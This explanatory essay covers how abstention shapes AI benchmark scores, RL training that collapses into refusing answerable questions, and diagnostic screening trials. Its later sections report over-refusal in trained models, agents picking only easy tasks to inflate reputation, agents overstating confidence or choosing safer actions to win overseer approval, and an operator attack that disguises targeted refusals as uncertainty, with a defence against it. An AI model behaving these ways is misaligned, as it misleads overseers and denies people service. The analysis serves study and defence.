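### What the higher scores change

The highest net score rose from 4.8 at launch to 44 on a 2026 leaderboard that used the original questions, and then to 67 on version 1.1. A model that declined everything would still score 0, now far below the top. The best models also have precision well above 50 percent, so declining questions at random would lower their scores. The worry that the benchmark rewards answering less has therefore largely gone for the leading models, but it remains for weak ones. Qwen3.5 4B could still gain 57 points by refusing every question.

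Models with similar net scores can also behave very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) used the original questions and reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon had an accuracy of 50 percent and a hallucination rate of 15 percent, compared with 63 and 51 percent for Astra. Astra therefore gave 13 more right answers and about 11 more wrong ones per hundred questions. The net scores are nearly equal because right and wrong answers carry equal weight, but a hospital would probably prefer Argon and a quiz player would probably prefer Astra.

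The hallucination rate also counts toward a more prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into a score out of 100. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10 percent, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5 percent. A model that declined every question would thus receive 5 points.

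Five points make a much bigger difference at the bottom of the index than at the top. On Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI* page, LFM3-1.7B has an index score of 6. By those weights, about 4.6 of the 6 points come from its low hallucination rate and about 0.7 from its accuracy. Liquid AI's image-reading model, LFM3-VL-2B, scores 2, which is less than a program that only wrote "I don't know" would get. Giving points for a low hallucination rate only to models that reach some minimum accuracy would prevent this.

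### Short texts and long answers

When a model writes a biography or a report, each doubtful fact it leaves out has the same effect as a question it declines to answer. Precision is then the share of stated facts that are true, so the model can raise it by stating only the facts it is most likely to get right.

*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) introduced this kind of measure. It asked models to write biographies, split each one into statements containing a single fact, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. A biography with only three statements, all true, would score 100 percent, higher than the 90 percent for one with 45 true statements and five false ones. The average also left out people whose biographies a model declined to write, so a model could skip obscure people without lowering its score. As a partial remedy, the software published with the paper by default lowers the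 score of any text with fewer than ten facts.

Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues (2024) added a measure of recall in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. (This is a different Wei from the first author of the SimpleQA paper.) Their test set, LongFact, asks for detailed answers about a concept or an object. Nobody can list every true fact about a subject, so they chose a number K to stand for how many true facts a reader would want. If an answer contains S true facts and N unsupported ones, then:

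Precision = S / (S + N)

Recall at K = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an answer has no true facts, F1@K is 0. The table shows the effect on three imaginary answers when K is 64, one of the two values the researchers used.

| Answer | True facts | False facts | Precision | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.27 |
| Long, with some errors | 64 | 16 | 80% | 0.89 |
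| Short answer plus 54 guesses | 37 | 27 | 58% | 0.58 |

The short answer ranks first on precision alone and last on F1@64. F1@64 therefore avoids favoring short answers, but it can reward long answers that contain many errors. The answer in the last row is the short answer plus 54 more statements, half of them false, and it scores more than twice as high. The scores also depend on K. When K is 178, the other value the researchers used, the long answer's score falls to 0.50. A large K makes sense for an encyclopedia article, but when a question needs only ten facts, even a complete answer would score badly.

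Not all evaluators have adopted the recall term. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, it charted the average hallucination rate of seven models. On the FActScore prompts, the rates ranged from 3.7 to 37.7 percent. Differences that large are unlikely to come from response length alone, but smaller ones are hard to interpret without knowing how many facts each model stated.

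Some 2026 benchmarks for professional work instead specify in advance what a complete answer must contain. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, gives models 120 legal tasks, such as writing a memo from a set of case documents. Three judge models each check the work against a list of criteria and pass it only if it meets every one. Any material hallucination reduces the score for the task to zero. MLCR-AA, a medical-records test, similarly requires an answer to be complete and not contradict the record.

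Under these rules, a cautious two-line memo fails because it is incomplete. But the rules are a poor test of whether a model abstains when it should, because omitting a required point and inventing it both score zero. When a model is unsure of a required point, guessing can't lower its score, just as on an ordinary accuracy benchmark, so omission is safer only for optional claims.

### Filters that delete doubtful claims

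Developers can also raise a text's precision after the model has written it. A filter splits the text into claims, estimates how likely each is to be true, and deletes those below a threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set that threshold with conformal prediction, whose guarantees can be satisfied by an uninformative output. The user picks a probability, such as 90 percent, and the method guarantees that the remaining text will be free of errors at least that often.

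A filter that must leave no errors in a text can always succeed by deleting everything. Even if it tries to keep more, it may have to delete a lot, because a long text has many chances for error. Suppose a text has 20 claims, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being true. On average 19 are true, but the chance that all 20 are is only 36 percent. For a 90 percent chance that every remaining claim is true, a filter that cannot tell the claims apart can keep only two. It would delete the other 18, about 17 of which are true. If each claim had a 99 percent chance of being true, the filter could keep ten.

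Real filters can do better than this if their confidence scores separate true claims from false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto reported correctness guarantees of 80 to 90 percent while keeping most of the original text. But Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, warn that imperfect scores can make a filter remove many accurate and valuable claims. Here, the equivalent of coverage is the share of claims the filter keeps. A developer who advertises a filtered system as 90 percent error-free should publish that share too, preferably with the share of true claims the filter deleted.

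### When the treatment of refusals decides the ranking

A benchmark can also penalize answering less, depending on how the evaluator counts refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an extreme example, in which Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 in two ways on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. The model ranked second, with 93.18 percent, when its score included Claude Opus 4.8's answers, and 94th, with 55.56 percent, when refusals counted as failures.

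These refusals were a matter of policy. Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. The refusals therefore don't indicate whether the model knew the answer, as a reply of "I don't know" would. The classifiers flagged prompts by subject rather than difficulty.

The two scores allow a rough estimate of Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. Opus 4.8's answers added 37.62 percentage points, so at least that share of the questions must have been refused. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.38 percent of them. Since it got 55.56 percent of the whole set right, it was right on at least 89 percent of those it answered. It ranked near the bottom because it answered too few questions, and there is no sign that its science knowledge was poor.

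The relevant score depends on how someone used Fable 5. Software developers who used Anthropic's programming interface got an outright refusal when the classifiers flagged a prompt, unless they had turned on the option to retry with Opus 4.8. Without that option, 55.56 percent was the realistic figure for questions like these. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, so 93.18 percent was closer to what their users would get. The choice of score mattered far less outside the flagged subjects. Across Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent.

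Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported Fable 5's results with and without the tasks on which Opus 4.8 had stepped in. On the tasks Fable 5 did without help, it passed 22.8 percent, compared with 23.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. When the other tasks were included, the pass rate was 22.0 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for GPT-5.5. The first comparison is a better measure of Fable 5's own ability, while the second better reflects what a customer would receive.

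AA-Omniscience's grading instructions class a refusal as "not attempted", whatever the reason for it. If no other model answers in its place, a policy refusal would therefore lower a model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, just as admitting ignorance would, even though it counts as a failure on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis labels Fable 5.2's leading scores "Default Fallback", so a substitute model may have given some of the answers behind them.

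## Why would a system come to take only easy cases?

The benchmarks in the previous section rank finished models, but developers can also use a similar scoring rule as a training reward, which changes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With an error penalty of λ, the model should learn to follow Chow's rule and answer whenever its chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that under some conditions the model instead learns to decline almost every question, including ones it could easily answer.

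A system can also come to take only easy cases because someone benefits from a high success rate. Most of the evidence for this is about people, and the same effect in AI agents is still largely a prediction.

### How the training signal fades

Suppose a model answers a question with probability s, and its answer would be right with probability q. An answer is then worth m = q − λ(1 − q) points on average. The training algorithm doesn't set s directly. It adjusts an internal score v, which an S-shaped function converts into s. The push that the reward exerts on v is:

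s(1 − s) × m

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, known as a KL anchor, to stop training from damaging what the model could already do. If v₀ is the original score and β is the weight of the penalty, the anchor pulls v back with a force of:

s(1 − s) × β(v₀ − v)

The two forces share the factor s(1 − s). It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers once in a hundred tries, and about 0.0001 when it answers once in ten thousand. As the model answers less often, the reward does less to encourage good answers and the anchor does less to bring the model back.

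The anchor is also too weak to stop a model from declining every question. If a model originally answers 88 percent of the time, declining everything adds ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, to the measured drift. Che and colleagues put typical anchor weights between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty for declining everything is at most about 0.11 points per question. An anchor that measured the drift in the opposite direction would prevent this collapse, but standard training doesn't use one.

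This matters mainly because a model uses the same internal machinery for all questions. If each question had its own v, the hard ones would settle at "decline" and the easy ones at "answer". Instead, when the hard questions push down a setting they share with the easy ones, the model answers fewer easy questions too. Once it answers very few of either, the easy questions push the setting back up too weakly to reverse the change quickly.

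In the 1,000-case example with a penalty of 9, System A averages −1 point per case if it answers everything, 0.18 if it answers only the 200 easy cases, and 0 if it answers nothing. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise from −1 towards 0 as A stopped answering, which would look like progress. According to Che and colleagues, the average loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so the average keeps improving for a long time.

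The collapse depends on three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average, because the share of right answers is below λ / (1 + λ). System A meets this condition at a penalty of 9, since 80 percent is below 90, but not at a penalty of 3, where the threshold is 75 percent.
- The questions share a confidence signal with a limited range.
- Abstaining is one of the actions the model can take during training.

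Removing any one of these prevents the collapse in the kind of system that Che and colleagues analysed.

GRPO, a popular training algorithm, adds its own distortion. It has the model respond to the same question several times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth is wrong. The average reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's adjusted reward is −√7 for every value of λ. A single right answer among seven abstentions would get +√7.

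Once answers are rare, the penalty therefore acts as if it were 1, and the threshold for answering falls to 50 percent. If the developer had set the penalty at 4.5, the algorithm would encourage answers with a 50 to 82 percent chance of being right, which the developer wanted the model to withhold. Some versions of GRPO discard groups in which every response earned the same reward. Che and colleagues proved that this doesn't prevent the collapse either.

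### The collapse in real models

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, in three runs with a penalty of 4.5. Four fifths of the training questions were hard ones, which the model got right only 15 to 35 percent of the time. The rest were easy ones, which it got right at least 90 percent of the time. The model had to begin each response with a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer.

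They then followed 500 other questions that the model could reliably answer. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B, which is about five times as large, in a single run. The table gives the median probability of answering.

| Run | Start | Step 10 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 1.000 | at most 0.008 | at most 0.00002 |
| 1.5B model, control | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B model | 0.555 | close to 0 | 1.0 |
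| 7B model, control | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

When the researchers forced the smaller model to answer, sampling 256 responses to each question, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer. In the control runs, they switched off the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else unchanged. The model kept answering the easy questions, which is strong evidence that the hard ones caused the collapse.

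By the end of training, the reward's push on the collapsed 1.5B model was 0, compared with 108 in the control. The average reward rose early in two of the three runs, as the theory predicts. In the third, the collapse was complete before the first measurement period ended.

When given the option to abstain, the 7B model initially answered only 51 percent of the questions it could answer. Within ten training steps it had almost stopped answering, and for roughly 6,000 steps it answered about once in ten thousand tries. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that it comes late. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, because the model still declined many of these questions most of the time.

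These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how common it is. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions to meet their first condition, and used one family of models and short factual questions. They did not test models that refuse in their own words instead of choosing between two symbols. Their proof doesn't strictly cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. The experiments did use such models, however.

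TruthRL, a training method from 2025, used a similar reward and reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues point out that it sets the penalty at 1. A model that answers everything then loses points overall only if it is right less than half the time, and the training questions may have been easy enough to keep it above that level. GRPO's distortion also makes no difference, because it turns every penalty into 1 and TruthRL's penalty is already 1.

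Other question sets would be riskier. Only three of the 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience results had a net score above zero. Che and colleagues infer that training on such questions with a penalty of 1 would at first push at least 33 of the models towards abstaining. Their inference depends on a model refusing whenever its confidence is below a sharp cut-off, but GPT-4o did not behave that way in the confidence experiment described earlier.

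### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The term with c has its highest average value when c equals the true chance of being right. The model always answers during training, so the training signal can't shrink because the model becomes less likely to answer. The developer applies a confidence threshold only after training.

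The weight α has to be greater than 1. If it were 0, a model that had a 30 percent chance of being right and reported 30 percent confidence would average 0.79 points. A model that was always wrong and reported zero confidence would earn 1 point, so training would reward the first model for getting worse at hard questions. With α at 2, the first model would average 1.39 points and the second would still earn 1.

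Che and colleagues used a weight of 2 with the same mix of questions. In the 1.5B model, coverage rose from 47 percent to around 80 percent, while accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The 7B model finished with 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy, again in a single run. A small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so these experiments don't show whether the method would work with confidence stated in words.

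### A reward that works like a switch

Collapse is the extreme case, but even when a model keeps answering, developers may be unable to set its coverage by adjusting the reward. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TruthRL several times, changing only the reward for abstaining. A right answer always earned 1 point and a wrong answer always lost 1.

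With an abstention reward of −1, abstaining was no better than being wrong, and the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further had little effect, and not always in the expected direction.

A model that followed Chow's rule would answer when its chance of being right was above (1 + r) / 2, where r is the reward for abstaining. Raising r from −1 to −0.9 should therefore have removed only answers with less than a 5 percent chance of being right. The next table compares this threshold with the model's coverage on three sets of factual questions.

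| Reward for abstaining | Answer if p is above | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

The threshold triples between the first row and the last, but coverage hardly changes, and on PopQA it is highest when the reward for abstaining is highest. At that reward, the model should have answered only when it had at least a 75 percent chance of being right. Only 62 percent of its answers to Natural Questions were right, so it was answering many questions it should have declined. Coverage therefore probably didn't stay flat because the model was either certain or clueless about almost every question, in which case any threshold would have separated the two groups.

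Across three models and three question sets, TruthRL's coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points within eight of the nine combinations. Coverage over all the tests ranged from 19 to 92 percent. This supports the view that TruthRL avoids a full collapse to near-zero coverage but gives developers little control over how much the model answers.

Terven and colleagues had similar trouble when they used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-14B to abstain. Without this training, the model answered 79.4 percent of the TriviaQA questions when told how confident it had to be to answer, and 42.9 percent of its answers were wrong. Four versions of the training reduced the share of questions answered to between 27.5 and 46.3 percent, and the share of answers that were wrong to between 22.1 and 31.0 percent. But the share of all questions answered correctly also fell, from about 45 percent to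 between 20 and 32 percent.

That was still an improvement under their scoring rule, which penalizes errors heavily. But they found no reliable differences between the four versions. In the two they checked, raising the required confidence from 65 to 85 percent lowered coverage by only about 2 points. They give one reason training may not teach a model to respond to the penalty. If every sampled response to a question is an answer, a higher penalty lowers all their rewards by the same amount under this scoring rule. The algorithm only compares the responses with one another, so the change cancels out.

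Zhang and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to Che and colleagues' using a different method. They trained a model only to answer accurately, then used a separate confidence score to decide which answers to release. This let them choose any level of coverage after training. At the same coverage as TruthRL, their system's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower on average.

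They also found that, of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3 percent wrong. A filter that checks whether several sampled answers mean the same thing did just as well, at 84.6 percent, without any training to abstain. TruthRL's advantage over that filter came from better answers rather than better choices about what to decline. All the models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might gain more from learning to abstain.

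### People judged by their success rates

A person judged by a success rate has a reason to avoid hard cases. Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?*, using Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994.

They compared the two states with others before and after publication. They also compared bypass patients with everyone admitted for a heart attack. Doctors choose who has bypass surgery but not who has a heart attack, so a change among the bypass patients alone would point to selection. They measured how ill patients were by each patient's hospital spending in the previous year.

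After the report cards appeared, the patients who received bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania became a healthier group relative to those elsewhere. Sicker patients were also more likely to end up at suitable hospitals, a benefit of publishing the figures. But overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

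Doctors described the same pressure. Schneider and Epstein surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). Of those who replied, 63 percent of the surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 percent of the cardiologists said they had more difficulty finding a surgeon for such patients.

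Other researchers judged New York's programme a success. Peterson and colleagues (1998), in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly*, found no sign that it had reduced access to surgery. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33 percent among the state's Medicare patients, compared with 19 percent nationally. Either better surgery or turning away the patients most likely to die would produce that result, because the figure counts only people who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following all heart-attack patients, whether or not they had surgery.

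Job training is a less clear-cut case. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US programme that began in the 1980s, training centres could earn extra money if enough of their trainees had jobs soon after leaving. A centre could improve its results by accepting people who would have found work anyway, a practice known as cream-skimming.

Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, examined whether staff at a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured more employable applicants. The staff preferred less employable ones, despite the financial incentive to take easy cases, apparently because they cared more about helping people in need than about the centre's figures.

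The incentive itself was badly designed. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) used data from an experiment that randomly assigned applicants to training or a control group. They found that the short-term results by which the government judged the centres had little relation, and sometimes a negative one, to how much the training raised people's later earnings. Rewarding a success rate creates pressure to pick easy cases, but whether people give in to it also depends on what else they care about. For an AI agent, that would depend largely on its training.

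### Adjusting for difficulty

The usual reply is that evaluators can adjust for how hard the cases were. New York did this from the beginning. It estimated how many of a surgeon's patients would die given their age and illnesses, divided the actual number of deaths by that estimate, and multiplied this ratio by the state's average death rate. A surgeon who took very sick patients would not look worse than others merely because more of them died.

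The same method works on the 1,000-case example. System A gets 99 percent of the easy cases right, so with A as the standard, a system that answers the 200 easy cases should get 198 right. System B gets 196 right, or 0.99 of the expected number. A scores 1 by definition, so B's 18-point lead in precision disappears.

The adjustment can only use what the records contain. Dranove and colleagues note that doctors know more about their patients than a report card's designers do, so doctors can still choose patients who are healthier than their records suggest. An AI agent may similarly have unrecorded signs that a task will be hard.

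The people being evaluated may also supply the records. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the reported share of New York bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 percent between 1989 and 1991. Some of the increase may have come from more careful record-keeping, but each additional illness recorded raised the expected number of deaths, which made the surgeon look better.

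Even a perfect adjustment would correct only the score for the cases a system accepts. B's ratio of 0.99 is fair, but it doesn't reflect the 800 cases that B declined. The adjustment removes the reward for avoiding hard cases but doesn't reward a system for accepting them.

### Agents that build a reputation on simple tasks

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a future market in which AI agents bid for tasks from people and other agents. Clients would choose among them partly by reputation, which might be a tamper-proof record of the cost and quality of every task an agent had completed. The researchers warn that an agent "can inflate its reputation by only accepting simple, low-risk tasks". Making the record tamper-proof wouldn't prevent this, because every entry would be true.

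In their proposal, reputation does more than attract clients. Agents with little of it would face spending limits and compulsory supervision, while agents with a lot would work with minimal intervention. Suppose a market gave this freedom to any agent with at least 95 percent of its tasks completed correctly. System B would qualify with 98 percent and System A would not with 80 percent, although A is better at the tasks B accepts. B could then use its new freedom on hard tasks, about which its record contains no evidence. (Limits on what a record can earn would reduce this danger.)

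Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials, each for a particular skill such as translating legal documents. They would also judge how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning. Credentials would stop an agent from using a record in simple data entry to win legal work. But an agent could still earn the legal credential by translating only short, routine contracts, unless the credential included a measure of how hard the documents were.

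The warning is a plausible prediction, given how the surgeons responded, but the paper describes no agent that has done this and contains no experiment testing whether one would. An agent could behave this way without intending to deceive, since an operator who wants more business could program it to bid only on tasks it is almost certain to complete.

### Choosing a safer action to win approval

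An agent can also avoid difficulty without turning down any tasks. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must state its confidence before it acts and may go ahead if that confidence reaches a threshold. They prove that if the most valuable action sometimes has a chance of success below the threshold, the agent cannot always choose that action, state its true chance of success and win approval.

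In those situations the agent can state its confidence honestly and let the overseer block the action, or it can overstate its confidence. It can also choose a safer, less valuable action, state its confidence honestly and win approval, which the researchers call conservative refusal. An agent that does this acts on every task it receives, so its coverage is 100 percent and its precision is high, but neither figure shows that it did only the easy part of the job.

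Suppose a client asks a coding agent to restructure a program, which it has a 70 percent chance of doing correctly. It could instead rename a few variables, with a 95 percent chance of success but only 0.3 of the value. The overseer approves anything with a stated confidence of at least 90 percent. In the model of Lovén and colleagues, with the weight on autonomy set to 1, the agent's expected payoff is:

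value of the action if approved − w × [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

Here, r is the stated confidence, p is the true chance of success, and w is how heavily the score penalizes inaccurate confidence. The table gives the payoffs for two values of w.

| Choice | Stated confidence | Approved | Payoff, w = 1 | Payoff, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructure, honest | 70% | No | −0.21 | −2.10 |
| Restructure, overstated | 90% | Yes | 0.75 | −1.50 |
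| Rename variables, honest | 95% | Yes | 0.25 | −0.18 |

The agent does best by overstating its confidence when the penalty is light and by renaming variables when it is heavy. Part of the reason is that even an honest agent is penalized less on predictable tasks, since p(1 − p) is 0.21 for the restructuring and about 0.05 for the renaming. A developer who noticed exaggerated confidence and raised the penalty could therefore end up with an honest agent that avoids difficult work.

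That is only an illustration. In most of their analysis, Lovén and colleagues assume that the agent picks the most valuable action and ask only what confidence it will state. They leave open how an agent would behave if it could adjust both its action and its stated confidence. Their theorem shows that the three goals conflict, but it doesn't show that agents will resolve the conflict by choosing easier actions. An agent can do that only if a safer action is reliable enough to clear the threshold; otherwise it has to abstain. Their experiments, which picked the best of several model outputs, fit the prediction that agents will overstate their confidence, but they are not evidence that agents drift towards easier work.

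One remedy they propose is to have the confidence stated by a separate component that isn't rewarded for winning approval. Like Che and colleagues' repair, this separates the estimate of success from the decision to act. It removes the reason to exaggerate, but the analysis again assumes that the agent keeps choosing the most valuable action. An agent rewarded for winning approval could still switch to renaming variables.

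### Refusals disguised as uncertainty

None of the causes described so far requires anyone to intend harm to the people whose cases the system declines, but an operator can also disguise deliberate refusals as uncertainty. Stephan Rabanser calls this attack Mirage in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. The operator picks a type of case and trains the model to spread its probabilities almost evenly over the possible answers for those cases, keeping the right answer slightly more likely than the others.

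Suppose a lender has 10,000 applications, 200 of them from a group it wants to avoid. Its model would judge 95 percent of the group's applications correctly, but the lender has trained it to report only 55 percent confidence on all 200. If the system answers only when its reported confidence is at least 80 percent, it won't answer any of them. If it answers the other 9,800, its coverage is 98 percent and its precision may be excellent.

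Checking calibration can expose the deception, because the model reports 55 percent confidence on these cases but is right on 95 percent of them, a gap of 40 points. If the model is perfectly calibrated on everything else, the average gap over all 10,000 applications is only 0.8 points, so an auditor has to check that confidence level separately.

The lender could still cheat by giving the auditor an honest model and using the manipulated one on customers. Rabanser's defence, Confidential Guardian, therefore combines the calibration check with a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic method lets the lender show that the confidence figures come from the model it uses on customers, without revealing how the model works.

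The auditor also needs test cases with known answers, and those cases must include people from the targeted group. If they don't, the model will appear well calibrated and the lender will pass the audit.

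## What happens to the cases a system declines?

When a system declines a case, someone still needs the answer. If a program rejects a patient's scan, the patient may still have the disease the program was meant to detect, and whether a doctor finds it depends on what the clinic does next. Precision doesn't measure what happens to these patients, and neither do the accuracy figures in many medical studies, because researchers often calculate them only from the images a program could read.

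Some of the best-documented examples of declined cases come from screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Treatment works best if it starts early. Clinic staff photograph the back of each eye, and a program reports that it found disease, that it found none, or that the images are "ungradable", meaning too poor to judge. An ungradable result is an abstention, though it usually reflects the quality of the photograph rather than low confidence in a diagnosis.

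### The IDx-DR trial

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. One of its algorithms checks whether the photographs are good enough, and another looks for retinopathy in those that pass.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Abràmoff also ran the company that makes IDx-DR, the system it tested. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for IDx-DR. Expert photographers then took more detailed images, which a specialist reading centre graded to establish who had more than mild disease.

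Of the 900 participants, 892 completed all the procedures, but the main results cover only 819. Of the other 73, 40 had no complete grade from the reading centre, so nobody could check IDx-DR's result. The remaining 33 had a grade, but IDx-DR classed their images as inadequate. It therefore gave a result for 819 of the 852 people with a grade, or 96.1 percent.

Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, was 87.2 percent. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly cleared, was 90.7 percent. Both figures were above the trial's goals of 85 and 82.5 percent.

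Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case for the 40 people without a grade by assuming that the reading centre would have contradicted IDx-DR every time. Sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent and specificity to 89.8 percent. But this calculation leaves out the 33 people whom IDx-DR declined, who matter most for judging the effect of abstention.

### Counting the cases without a result

A standard accuracy table for a medical test has two rows, one for positive results and one for negative. Adding a third row for people who got no result keeps them in the totals. These are the counts for the 852 people with a grade:

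| IDx-DR's result | People with the disease | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| No result | 10 | 23 |
| Total | 208 | 644 |

Without the third row, sensitivity is 173 out of 198, or 87.4 percent. (The published 87.2 percent comes from a statistical model.) If the 10 people with the disease who got no result count as missed, sensitivity is 173 out of 208, or 83.2 percent, which is below the trial's goal. If the clinic instead sends everyone without a result to an eye doctor, who finds the disease in those 10, sensitivity is 183 out of 208, or 88.0 percent. Specificity falls from 89.5 to 86.3 percent in both cases, because the 23 healthy people without a result either get no answer or make an unnecessary trip.

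Neither way of counting is right for every clinic. Counting the missing results as failures measures what the software achieved by itself. Counting them as referrals fits a clinic where every referred patient sees a doctor, but in practice many won't. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

The people missing from the results also differed from those included. Among the 73 who completed the procedures but were left out, 48 percent had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10 percent of those included. About 47 percent were Black, compared with 28 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, although a gap that wide in the share of Black participants would rarely arise by chance. The 73 include the 40 without a grade, so IDx-DR's image check can't account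 for all of these differences.

Dense cataracts, which cloud the lens, often make the retina impossible to photograph, and patients who have them need to go to an eye clinic whether or not they have retinopathy. For this reason, *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*, a 2022 study of human graders, kept ungradable images in its analysis.

Reporting standards already cover missing results. Under STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, authors should explain how they handled indeterminate results, and the FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests advises against discarding them. Abràmoff and colleagues published enough detail for readers to fill in the third row, but others often leave that detail out when they repeat the results. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review from 2026, attributes the 87.2 and 90.7 percent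 to trials "involving 900 patients", although the figures come from 819.

### The same software without eye drops

In the IDx-DR trial, nearly a quarter of participants needed drops to widen their pupils before the software gave a result. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR without drops at a German diabetes centre. Ophthalmologists also examined all 1,716 patients after pupil dilation, and their findings served as the reference standard.

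Staff could not get the necessary photographs from 133 patients, and IDx-DR rejected the images of another 438. It therefore gave a result for only 66.7 percent of patients. Of the 313 patients with more than mild disease, it flagged 165, cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. Of the other 1,403, it flagged 164, cleared 798 and gave no result for 441.

The next table compares the two studies under each way of counting the missing results. All the figures come from the raw counts.

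| Patients without a result | Trial: sensitivity | Trial: specificity | Germany: sensitivity | Germany: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% | 90.2% | 83.0% |
| Counted as failures | 83.2% | 86.3% | 52.7% | 56.9% |
| Counted as referrals | 88.0% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 56.9% |

By itself, IDx-DR identified barely half of the German patients who had the disease, although the first row alone makes it look slightly more reliable at finding disease in Germany than in the trial. Of the patients without a result, 23 percent had more than mild disease, compared with 16 percent of those with a result.

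IDx-DR could still have been useful there. If the clinic had sent every flagged patient and every patient without a result to an ophthalmologist, it would have referred 900 people and avoided about 48 percent of the examinations. It would have missed 18 of the 313 patients with the disease. But if only half of the 130 sick patients without a result had kept their appointments, sensitivity would have dropped from 94.2 to 73.5 percent, even if every flagged patient had turned up.

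Poschkamp and colleagues also ran the photographs through a competing program, RetCAD, which scores any image it receives. RetCAD covered 94.3 percent of patients but missed about 80 patients with more than mild disease at its standard setting. A clinic that referred everyone without a result would therefore have found more disease with IDx-DR, despite its lower coverage. It would also have made 900 referrals instead of 369.

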